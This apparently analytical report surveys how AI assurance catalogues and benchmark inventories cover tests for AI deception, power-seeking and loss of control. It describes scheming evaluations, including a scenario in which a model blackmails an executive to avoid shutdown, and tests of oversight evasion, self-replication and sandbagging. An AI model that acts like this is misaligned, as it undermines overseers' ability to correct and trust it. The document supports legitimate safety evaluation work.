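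OpenGuardrails is a protocol for checking what agents send and receive. At each model call, it passes the request and response to a detector, which returns a verdict. The protocol covers harmful content and system compromise. A false progress report, such as "all the tests passed", might not trigger a detector for either.

### Borderline entries

The fourth agent security entry, the unofficial OWASP checklist, has the strongest case for being counted as an alignment tool, because the list of risks behind it includes "rogue agents", which sounds very much like loss of control. OWASP (2025) published that list on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology suppliers.

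Some of the other nine risks are relevant too. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes them in one line each. In "goal hijack", malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do, which is an ordinary security problem. But "tool misuse" can also result from an ambiguous prompt or excessive permissions. It would include an agent that deletes a company's only backup when told to free up disk space, even though nobody has attacked it. Under "identity and privilege abuse", agents may escalate the credentials they inherit. This looks a bit like power-seeking, although the summary calls it unintentional.

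So the checklist addresses autonomy risk and perhaps touches on power-seeking. It still doesn't meet the coding rule, because a person fills it in. It has 30 checks for ten risks, and for each check the user records evidence, gaps and next actions. A company might write, as evidence, that it can shut the agent down within a minute. That answer could be true and useful even if nobody had watched how the agent behaves as the shutdown approaches.

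The AI System Inventory and Agent Register, from the AI Assurance Institute, an Irish organisation, records each agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and any risky combinations of tools. This is useful because nobody can call an agent's action unauthorised without some record of its permissions, and many companies may not have one. The institute's second entry, a set of compliance workbenches, includes procedures for controlling agents. Both entries help an organisation decide what an agent may do, but neither description includes a test of whether the agent stays within those limits.

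Bernstein is software for running AI agents. It splits a goal into tasks, uses a non-AI program to assign them to several agents in separate workspaces, and runs automated checks on each output before accepting it. Users can replay the logs afterwards and verify the signed receipts offline. Such a system would make it harder for an agent to misreport its work, as long as the automated checks cover the right things. But Bernstein's description doesn't mention measuring how often agents lie or exceed their instructions.

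A looser rule would accept anything that helps people limit or monitor what agents do unsupervised. Autonomy risk would then have five entries: the checklist, the register, the workbenches, Bernstein and OpenGuardrails. Including xsoft comply, which logs an AI system's tool use and decisions for record-keeping under Korean law, would make six. Deception would have two at most, if truthfulness counted, and power-seeking would have one. The number of autonomy risk entries therefore depends heavily on whether controls count as well as tests, while the shortage of entries on deception and power-seeking depends on it much less.

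### How far 20 entries can go

Twenty recent entries are not a representative sample of the catalogue. Even if they were a random one, finding no deception tests among them would be consistent with the catalogue containing many. If one entry in ten tested for deception, a random sample of twenty would miss them all about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The chance of missing them all falls below 5% only when the true share reaches about 14%, or roughly 130 of the catalogue's 938 tools. A zero count in a random sample would therefore make it unlikely that as many as a fifth of the entries test for deception, but it would not be enough to distinguish a catalogue with 50 such tools from one with none.

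The actual sample is weaker than that because entries arrive in clusters. CREST and the AI Assurance Institute each supplied two of the 20 entries. If one laboratory had submitted its tests in the week after 12 November, the result could have been different. The sample also lacks older tools, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

On the other hand, recent entries should, if anything, favour recent concerns. At least seven of the 20 involve agents, for instance. If similar numbers of the people submitting tools in autumn 2026 had been working on tools to address deception, a few of those tools would probably have appeared among the 20.

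### Close cases elsewhere in the catalogue

Four older entries come close to the missing subjects. They are hand-picked, so they can't be added to the tally.

The OECD's *Amazon Nova Premier* entry from June 2026 comes closest to covering loss of control, because automated AI research was one of the three dangers Amazon tested for. A model that can do AI research by itself could help build its successors with fewer people watching.

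The entry gives little detail on that part. The tests it names, such as ProtocolQA and BioLP Bench, concern biology, laboratory work and weapons. The only conclusion it reports, that the model stayed below Amazon's critical threshold, concerns the same subjects. The remaining details are in the paper by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), which describes an evaluation of all three areas through automated benchmarks, attacks by experts and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

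These tests measure capability. Amazon has good reason to measure it before a release, since a model that cannot do something dangerous won't do it, whatever its tendencies. But if a model exceeds the threshold, Amazon would also need to know its propensity to do the dangerous thing.

The OECD's entry for the *Behavior Elicitation Tool* describes software that can bring out "any target behavior" in a language model. The user specifies the behaviour, and the software searches for prompts that produce it, adapting its attack to the model. The description does not exclude deception as a target, but the developers write about security vulnerabilities and "desired output patterns", so a keyword search for deception would not find the tool.

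A result from it would also be better evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do. If three prompts out of 5,000 got a model to lie about its instructions, a developer would want to know, but that wouldn't show how often the model lies to ordinary users, who aren't searching for such prompts.

Another entry, the OECD's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, presents a process for developers of the most powerful models. They identify risks through literature reviews, open-ended testing and modelling, set numerical thresholds, and then apply measures such as containment. The framework borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and calls for much of the work to be done before the final training run. Developers could apply every step to deception, although the description doesn't call for it, and they would still need a test that measures deception numerically.

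The OECD's *RAI Toolkit* entry has a similar limitation, in that it doesn't describe a test for deception. The toolkit links risk assessment, testing, simulated attacks and human review into one release process for AI agents, so that a company has dated evidence behind each decision to deploy. It maps results to the MIT AI Risk Repository, so unlike most tools in the catalogue, it has a place to record a deception result.

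If all four counted as coverage, the catalogue would seem to have a fair amount on loss of control. But a company that wanted to know whether its new agent hides mistakes would get only a process for managing the risk, a place to record the answer and a general-purpose search tool, and would have to write the test itself.

### The UK portfolio

The British list is far smaller. It opened in June 2023 with 14 case studies, according to *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, a summary of the launch by the law firm Burges Salmon. In *AI assurance techniques*, a later, undated post for the same firm, Whittaker put the total at 72. He describes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit as still running the portfolio, so the figure probably predates the unit's break-up in 2025, and the current number may be higher.

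The portfolio is small, so its overlap with the OECD catalogue has a limited effect. Even if all 72 case studies were among the 938 tools that Papademas and colleagues counted, they would make up less than 8% of the total.

Whittaker lists the portfolio's filters but doesn't break down its 72 entries by principle or technique. Such a breakdown wouldn't show deception tests separately anyway, because they would fall under performance testing.

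DSIT publishes a table of the stages at which each technique can be used. More techniques apply at the later stages, a pattern also found in the OECD's trust marks. Of the eight named techniques, two apply when an organisation is deciding what to build, three when it is gathering data, and all eight once the system is live. The table lists only possible uses, so it doesn't show which stages the 72 case studies cover.

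A case study on deception or loss of control might be expected in national security, where buyers have strong reasons to distrust systems they didn't build. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* is a case study on such purchases. The limitations the institute lists include the need for expertise from several disciplines and the reliance on suppliers, who "may be reluctant to share all relevant information" with the government.

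That sentence refers to concealment by people. For example, a supplier might withhold test results to protect a trade secret or a sale. This is an obstacle to assurance, and it would also hinder a deception test, because an outside tester needs access to the model and preferably to its logs. But a supplier could share everything it knows about a model and still not reveal the model's deception, if the model had deceived the supplier too.

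One case study doesn't show what the other 71 contain, but one person could read all 72 in a few days.

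## Whether other inventories show the same gaps

The OECD catalogue alone can't show whether deception tests are scarce or just unlisted. Several research teams have made their own inventories of AI tools, safeguards and benchmarks, mostly by searching, so a tool didn't need a vendor seeking publicity or many GitHub users to be included. If these inventories have the same gaps as the catalogues, the missing kinds of tools are probably scarce. Otherwise, the catalogues are leaving out tools that exist.

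None of the inventories is a census, and each team's search rules explain a good deal of what it found.

### Audit tools up to 2023

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools that people use, or could use, to audit AI systems. They began in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government reports and existing lists, and grouped them by purpose. They then searched Google and GitHub for more tools in the groups with few examples until they found no new ones. This and similar searches added 181 tools by October 2022 and another 61 by September 2023. They also interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them.

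They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them. In the paper's text, 184 tools help auditors choose and manage standards and 116 analyse a system's performance (its summary table gives 194 and 126). Another 43 help auditors discover harms, 13 support advocacy after an audit, and 2 help auditors communicate their results. Many of the standards tools are not technical. They include 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% of the group comes with code or data.

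This way of sorting gives little information about risk. Fairness is an exception, since it has its own category under performance analysis, next to accuracy, explainability and qualitative analysis. Deception, power-seeking and loss of control have no category. A test for hidden rule-breaking would probably have gone under accuracy evaluation, which includes benchmarks and adversarial testing.

Ojewale and colleagues searched hardest in the categories where they had found the fewest tools, so the shares of their 390 tools don't reflect the shares in the wider supply. The extra searching also makes their low counts fairly convincing, since they still found only two tools for communicating results. They don't seem to have searched specifically for tools that address deception, so the absence of such tools is much weaker evidence of a gap.

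In the interviews, some auditors complained that checklists focused too narrowly on fairness, and one, from a civil society group, asked for "tools that describe the non-fairness components of an audit". A government auditor who had been piecing together open-source tools by hand wanted a single resource that also covered explainability, privacy and transparency. The OECD principles already include all of those subjects.

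The inventory is best read as a record of the tools available when its search ended, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Its audits concern deployed systems, such as hiring software and online platforms. Almost all the tools are in English and come from Western organisations. Ojewale and colleagues also tried Baidu and regional keywords but found nothing to add, and they concluded that their method was probably missing tools that exist elsewhere.

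### Governance tools in the research literature

For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched for academic papers using combinations of terms such as "responsible AI", "AI assurance" and "ethical AI framework". They took the top 100 results for each combination from Google Scholar and Scopus, which left 1,313 papers after they removed duplicates. They then discarded irrelevant and unsuitable ones, leaving 226 tools. They also went through the tools in five earlier reviews, including the audit inventory by Ojewale and colleagues, so the two lists partly overlap.

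Kuehnert and colleagues sorted the tools by intended user and by the stage of an AI system's life they address. Most are for designers and developers, and concern data, modelling or testing. Few are for an organisation's leaders or the people a system affects, and few address whether to build the system at all.

This seems to conflict with the OECD's trust marks, which Papademas and colleagues found mostly at the stages of verification and operation. Part of the conflict is a matter of definition, because Kuehnert and colleagues recorded the stage a tool addresses, regardless of when people use it. For example, they put model cards (short descriptions of a trained model) under modelling, although users read them after release. The two teams could therefore have assigned the same tool to different stages.

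They sort tools by two criteria, neither of which is a type of risk. Their rules would also have excluded many deception tests. Their listed search terms include "ethics", "auditing" and "risk management", but not "alignment", "deception" or "safety". They also excluded tools that were too specific, such as those for a single type of model at one stage of development. A test that checks language-model agents for hidden rule-breaking just before release fits that description fairly well. So does a bias test for a single type of classifier, but many general fairness toolkits would pass this rule.

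Only about 82 of the roughly 226 tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tools were usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence.

### A bias rule outside its setting

Some tools have known faults. Kaye and Dixon reviewed tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted. The overwhelming majority dealt with fairness and explainability. Of all the tools they reviewed, more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be unsuitable for the purpose. In 2023, at least 12 items in the OECD catalogue did the same.

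One of the measures is the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice. Under guidelines from 1978, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate is evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

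The guidelines describe this as a rough signal and state that a smaller difference can sometimes amount to adverse impact, while a larger one sometimes doesn't. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces the law, described the rule as an initial check that investigators use. Programmers have written the 80% threshold into fairness software, usually without the caveats, and people use that software outside hiring and outside the United States.

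Comparing success rates can easily hide a problem when nearly everyone succeeds. If a bank approves 96% of men's applications for a basic account and 90% of women's, the women's rate is 94% of the men's, so the bank passes comfortably. But it turns away 10% of women and 4% of men, which makes a woman two and a half times as likely to be refused. If the programmer had compared refusals instead, the bank would have failed on the same records. Comparing success rates is a reasonable way to spot a problem in hiring, where most applicants are unsuccessful.

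Some software goes further and adjusts a system until it passes. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the lender approves three more women in every hundred, the ratio becomes 0.80 and the software reports success. The score doesn't depend on which three women are approved or whether they can afford the loan.

A system can also pass for every group the user thought to check and still treat a combination of groups badly. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and approves 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women then have equal approval rates, and so do Black and white applicants. But the lender approves Black women only two-thirds as often as Black men or white women. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

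A user who knew the rule's history could still learn something from it. But software that applies the rule blindly still counts as a full entry in a tally of fairness tools. Fairness's lead over deception is therefore smaller in working tests than in entries, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

### Safeguards that experts recommend

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects advice instead of tools. The researchers read 13 prominent documents from 2023 to 2025, including US government guidance on generative AI and a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and extracted every action meant to make an AI risk less likely or less harmful. They sorted all but 16 of the resulting 831 "mitigations" into 23 subcategories.

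Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations from 12 of the documents, followed by risk management with 125. Model alignment, which covers technical methods for getting AI systems to understand and follow human values and intentions, has 9 mitigations from 5 documents.

That makes about 14 recommendations on testing and auditing for every one on alignment, which looks like the pattern in the catalogues. The imbalance may even look worse here, because these documents mostly concern the developers of the most capable models, who have the most reason to worry about alignment.

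However, the subcategories describe kinds of action, not kinds of risk. A recommendation to test a model for deception would count as testing. One of the 13 documents, from the UK government, recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, and some of the 127 testing entries may be similar. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the mitigations by risk, but a scheme based mainly on stages and types of action fit more of them. Many of the mitigations don't specify a risk. The count can't show how many would help against deception.

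The totals also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. The US guidance supplied 203 mitigations and the UK document 170, so two of the 13 sources account for 45% of the database. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by dozens of experts, supplied 26. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* appears in both this inventory and the OECD catalogue, so the two aren't fully separate.

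Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a mitigation appears doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. They leave open whether the rare ones are neglected or just seldom mentioned. Alignment may be seldom mentioned because it's easier to tell a company to commission an audit than to tell it how to align a model.

### The benchmarks that companies report

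*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted individual benchmark questions and sorted them by risk. Its categories come from the EU code, which lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities relevant to large-scale risks.

Prandi and colleagues chose their benchmarks by reading what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had published about testing their models. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, and settled on six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which supplies 59% of the questions. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, supplies another 30%. The others are Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam wasn't in the companies' reports, but the researchers added it to see whether a newer benchmark did better.

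An AI model labelled the 194,955 questions because there were too many for people to read. To choose the model, experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and three models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, so it labelled the full set. Its agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. One question can have several labels, so the totals add up to more than the number of questions.

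| Category | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing text, images, audio and other media | Capability | 9,502 |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 |
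| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | 813 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | Capability | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge | Capability | 17 |
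| Harmful goal pursuit, resistance or power-seeking | Propensity | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

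Prandi and colleagues then worked out which categories contribute to each of four broad risks in the code. They assigned 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. But 813 of these are the questions on misalignment, which mostly come from philosophy exams in MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model may answer them correctly and still lie. The other 31 cover power-seeking (15), self-reasoning (11) and autonomy (5). The self-reasoning questions test whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge, which is only loosely related to loss of control.

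The count of 844 questions on loss of control could have been somewhat larger. The code's definition of loss of control, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full, lists deception as one possible source of such risks, but Prandi and colleagues put their 642 questions on manipulating, persuading and deceiving under harmful manipulation. Adding those to loss of control would raise the total to at most 1,486, still less than 0.8% of the corpus.

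### What the zeros can and cannot show

All six benchmarks consist of questions with scored answers. A test for evading oversight needs something to evade, such as a monitor or an approval step, which these benchmarks don't include. The choice of benchmarks therefore made zeros for evading oversight and self-replication almost inevitable. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission specialised tests, often confidential ones. They meant to compare the code's provisions with the evidence that companies routinely publish, and the zeros are good evidence for that comparison.

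The large numbers are less reliable, because most of the questions on hallucination are ordinary exam questions. The judge counted them as tests of hallucination because a model that gets the date of a treaty wrong, for example, has stated something false. MMLU contributes 88,648 such questions. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses ignorance with making things up, and that TruthfulQA's 738 questions are a better test. They also point out that many questions under "processing text, images, audio and other media" only describe a picture in words.

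BBQ accounts for 96.4% of the 56,249 bias questions, so leaving it out would reduce the total to about 2,000.

The labels also show signs of error. The judge found 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam that test for hallucination, 1,852 that test for harmful use of capabilities and 1,855 that test for unreliability. These are different tendencies, so the near-identical counts suggest that the judge gave most of the exam the same set of labels. The validation could also have missed mistakes in the rare categories. If 31 questions in 194,955 are relevant, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the good agreement with experts mostly reflects the common labels. A few missed questions on autonomy wouldn't change the overall picture, but the exact figure of 31 is not very reliable.

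### Newer inventories of benchmarks

Two inventories from 2026 used different selection rules and found much more on loss of control.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under four risks, then used the questions to grade 18 AI models. These are the four risks that developers who follow the EU code must always assess (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026): weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. People did the sorting by linking each benchmark to specific harms, with help from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and then linking those harms to the four risks.

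The resulting public dashboard has a row for loss of control, with scores out of 100 that range from 75.4 for Anthropic's models to 25.2 for Mistral's. The 31 questions on power-seeking, self-reasoning and autonomy that Prandi and colleagues found would have been little evidence to base such scores on. But the row doesn't show how common such benchmarks are, because Emmerson and colleagues chose the ones they thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk.

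This part of the supply may still be small. Emmerson and colleagues used two AI judges for answers that no fixed rule could mark. Of the 12,039 answers that both judges scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. This count is incomplete because some benchmarks don't need a judge, but the team also describes coverage as uneven across the risks.

Even when a category has many tools, their results can be misleading. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each question in several ways and placed it in an imaginary workplace with some pressure to finish the task. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each question, overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it didn't represent.

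*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 safety benchmarks in which an AI system can act, for example by running code or using other software, and records the main risks each one covers. The researchers found the benchmarks by searching academic databases and conference proceedings between January and March 2026 and following citations in both directions.

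| Main risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored data | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions in documents and web pages | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes with tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal by breaking constraints | 4 |
| Effects on the physical or wider environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

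Autonomy and control has six benchmarks, as many as privacy, including tests for self-replication, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. So people had built public tests for some of the things Prandi and colleagues gave a zero. All six date from 2025 or 2026, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with four of the six privacy benchmarks.

The inventory favours these subjects by design. Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that only examine what a model writes, such as the bias test BBQ, and fairness isn't one of their ten risks. Because they removed most bias tests before counting, their result can't show that the field has moved from bias to autonomy.

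Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks that touch on robustness but none that is mainly about it, whereas robustness was one of the three leading objectives in the OECD catalogue. Different definitions help explain the gap. Under robustness, Li and colleagues count failures such as acting on invented facts, letting one error lead to the next, or behaving differently when someone rephrases a request. They count attacks through hidden instructions separately, although the OECD files much the same thing under robustness, security and safety.

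Even in this inventory, only 6 of the 40 benchmarks look for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself. In 13 the danger comes from something planted in the agent's surroundings, in 9 from other agents, in 8 from incentives built into the task, and in 4 from a user who asks for harm. Li and colleagues conclude that the field tests too much for outside pressure and too little for the agent's own tendencies. The OECD's 20 newest entries show the same imbalance, with four tools that deal with the security of agents and none that deal with deception.

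They also ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, the result was 0.10, which is no better than chance. The four benchmarks measure different kinds of safety, so the disagreement doesn't mean any of them is wrong. But a company could choose the benchmark on which its model does well and truthfully report that the model had passed a safety test.

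In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed a larger set of 210 safety benchmarks, including bias tests, and sorted them by how much the makers already knew about the danger. In 170 of them, or 81%, the makers had settled both the risk and its trigger in advance, as when a bias test swaps one demographic group for another in a fixed sentence. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar problem, and only two look for problems nobody had foreseen.

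This doesn't give a number for deception, and a deception test can also have a fixed trigger, such as the £900 bill in the earlier example. But a model that recognises a familiar trigger may behave well only during the test, so relying heavily on fixed tests is a bigger problem for deception than for bias. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they leave out.

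### Agreement and sampling

The inventories differ most in how much they cover bias compared with autonomy. In the corpus of Prandi and colleagues, 56,249 questions concern bias and 5 concern autonomy. In the list by Li and colleagues, six benchmarks are mainly about autonomy and control, and bias isn't among the risks. Most of this difference comes from each team's criteria for inclusion.

| Inventory | What it counts | Could a bias test get in? | Could a deception test get in? |
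|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Audit tools, to September 2023 | Yes, with its own category | Yes, without a category |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Governance tools in published papers | Yes, if fairly general | Only if fairly general |
| Kaye and Dixon | Tools from governments and international bodies, to 2023 | Yes | Yes, if such a body offered one |
| Saeri and colleagues | Recommended actions | As a recommendation to test | As a recommendation to test |
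| Prandi and colleagues | Questions in six benchmarks | Yes, through BBQ | Hardly, given the question format |
| Li and colleagues | Benchmarks for AI agents, to March 2026 | Only if an agent acts | Yes, if an agent acts |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Selected questions on four risks | Only if it bears on one of the four | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Safety benchmarks of all kinds | Yes | Yes, but not counted separately |

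Inventories also count in different units. BBQ can count as one benchmark or as 58,492 questions. A test in which an agent spends an hour on a simulated company's accounts might count as one question, though it could take longer to build than a thousand multiple-choice items. Bias therefore looks larger relative to the other subject when an inventory counts questions instead of benchmarks.

Even with these caveats, the inventories agree on some points. The three collections of general tools for responsible AI include many for fairness, and none has a category for deception. Several inventories also show weak quality control, such as missing validation, borrowed rules or benchmarks with unstated limits. A team that searched specifically for tests of how agents behave found some for dangerous tendencies in the model, but more for outside attacks.

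The OECD was still adding entries to its catalogue in November 2026, eight months after Li and colleagues finished their search. Several public tests for autonomy and control existed by then, so a lack of available tests doesn't explain why none appear among the catalogue's 20 newest entries.

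## Where tests for deception, power-seeking and autonomy are kept

Some public tests for deception and power-seeking can be reached from the OECD catalogue in a few clicks. They run on Inspect, which the catalogue lists, but Inspect's entry doesn't mention them. Inspect is a software framework for building and running tests, and has been available for free since April 2024. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that has tested the most advanced AI models since November 2023.

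### How Inspect works

The basic unit in Inspect is a task, which combines a set of samples (the questions or situations for the model) with a solver and a scorer. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, either a single prompt or a loop in which an agent uses tools until it signals that it has finished. The scorer grades the result using a fixed rule or a second model. If the model will run code, the tester adds a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's mistakes from affecting other computers.

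The earlier test for hidden rule-breaking would fit this structure. The sample would contain the £900 bill, the £500 limit and the unanswered request for approval. The sandbox would hold the imaginary company's accounts, and the solver would give the agent a payments tool and prompt it for a final report. The scorer would compare the payment log with the report. Another team could then replace only the scorer to measure something else, such as how often the agent pays a bill twice.

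The OECD entry for Inspect describes the framework, listing the subjects it can cover, including coding, reasoning, knowledge and "behavior", and features such as a log viewer and sandboxing. Its tags are "evaluation", "large language model" and "multimodal interaction". A company that searched for "deception", "scheming" or "honesty" would miss the entry. The space for use cases, where somebody could have described a deception test, is empty.

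The entry correctly describes Inspect as a general framework. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it. Some of the work that seems to be missing from the catalogue may therefore run on a tool it already lists.

### Counting the tests in Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for the framework. The institute launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards, reasoning and general knowledge among the subjects the tests cover.

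A fuller list, UK AISI's *Evals*, had 222 tests on 20 June 2026. Of these, 129 came from Inspect Evals and 93 from Harbor, a separate framework whose tests are mostly about coding. The table counts only the Inspect Evals tests, each under the heading the institute gave it.

| Category | Tests in Inspect Evals |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20 |
| Safeguards | 20 |
| Coding | 18 |
| Knowledge | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 13 |
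| Science | 11 |
| Assistants | 9 |
| Mathematics | 7 |
| Professional | 6 |
| Scheming | 6 |
| Multimodal | 5 |

Most of the 129 tests in the collection measure general ability. These include 61 coding, reasoning, science, mathematics and multimodal tests, plus most of the knowledge tests. Only six tests, under 5%, cover scheming.

The institute's list has three tests for bias, half as many as for scheming, and no category for them. BBQ and BOLD are under Knowledge, and StereoSet is under Safeguards. Someone who browsed only the headings might conclude that nobody there tests for bias. The list does have a category for deception, whereas the OECD catalogue has a label for fairness but none for deception.

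That list's headings have also changed. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, which appears to be an older version of the list, has 109 tests, including two in a Bias category. Both versions have six tests under Scheming.

According to the June list, the three bias tests have 69,991 samples in total, while the six scheming tests have 889. One of the scheming tests, the blackmail scenario described below, counts as a single sample, though a tester can run it hundreds of times.

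### What the scheming tests measure

Two of the six test a model's propensity to misbehave. Agentic Misalignment makes the model an assistant in a fictional company that plans to replace it, and checks whether it resorts to an act such as blackmail. InstrumentalEval has 76 prompts, and a second model grades the answers for signs of self-preservation, resource acquisition, power-seeking and strategic deception. It is the only one of the six whose description names both deception and power-seeking. Because it grades written answers, a model could describe taking more computing power but never do so when given the chance.

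Three more tests, from Google DeepMind, measure capabilities. One checks whether a model can get around oversight. Another has ten tasks a model would need to master to spread by itself, such as setting up an email account, installing a model and handling a digital wallet. The third checks whether a model can reason about its own environment. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading oversight or self-replication in the benchmarks that companies routinely report, but anyone can download tests for both here.

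The sixth, SAD, measures situational awareness, which is what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. A high score may mean the model is better at noticing when it is being tested, but it doesn't mean the model is deceptive.

A seventh relevant test, MASK, is in a different category, Safeguards. It pressures a model to lie and checks whether the model contradicts its own beliefs. MASK and InstrumentalEval would both count under the coding rule for the OECD's 20 newest entries. A few neighbouring tests are closer to the borderline. In MakeMeSay, one AI system has to get another to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. This takes some cunning, but the game requires it, so a good score is evidence of capability rather than propensity.

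Outsiders can run all of these. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the 23 November release, one command installs the collection and another starts a test. Most tests need half a gigabyte of memory, although some of the DeepMind ones need up to 32 gigabytes. The user also needs access to a model, usually through a paid account with its developer.

It is easier to get a specialised test into the collection than into the OECD's catalogue through GitHub. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the collection, accepts code only from contributors it has approved, but others can add a listing to a register that links to their own code. The instructions set no minimum number of GitHub stars.

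When tests are public, however, developers can train models to pass them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. A model trained on the blackmail scenario might pass that test and still behave badly in a scenario it had never seen.

### What developers and the institute test themselves

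Other tests appear mainly as results, which developers publish in separate risk reports or in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the better-known experiments into four groups: hidden objectives, capability concealment, self-preservation and instrumental harm. CSIS emphasizes that these are stress tests, in which researchers deliberately give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

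The blackmail scenario belongs to the last group. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a model read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's test is now in a public collection, so a university can repeat it on another company's model.

An appendix to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives details of an evaluation for power-seeking. Readers can use the details to judge the design, but they would need the test environment and access to the model to repeat the result. A company looking for a tool could at best use the appendix as instructions for building one.

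Some checks depend on private records. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which misconfigured test systems had let Claude reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, it scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious. Claude may be an unreliable judge of its own behavior, but an outside group couldn't have searched by any method without the transcripts.

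The institute also develops its own tests. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes posts on autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance, escape from sandboxes and sabotage. RealityTest, from June 2026, measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in speech as well as text. It is close to a test of whether AI deceives consumers, and would be useful to a company with a telephone helpline.

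In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. One of the four was a snapshot of an unreleased model, so outsiders couldn't have run the same test at the time, even with the same software.

### The OECD's own record of scheming

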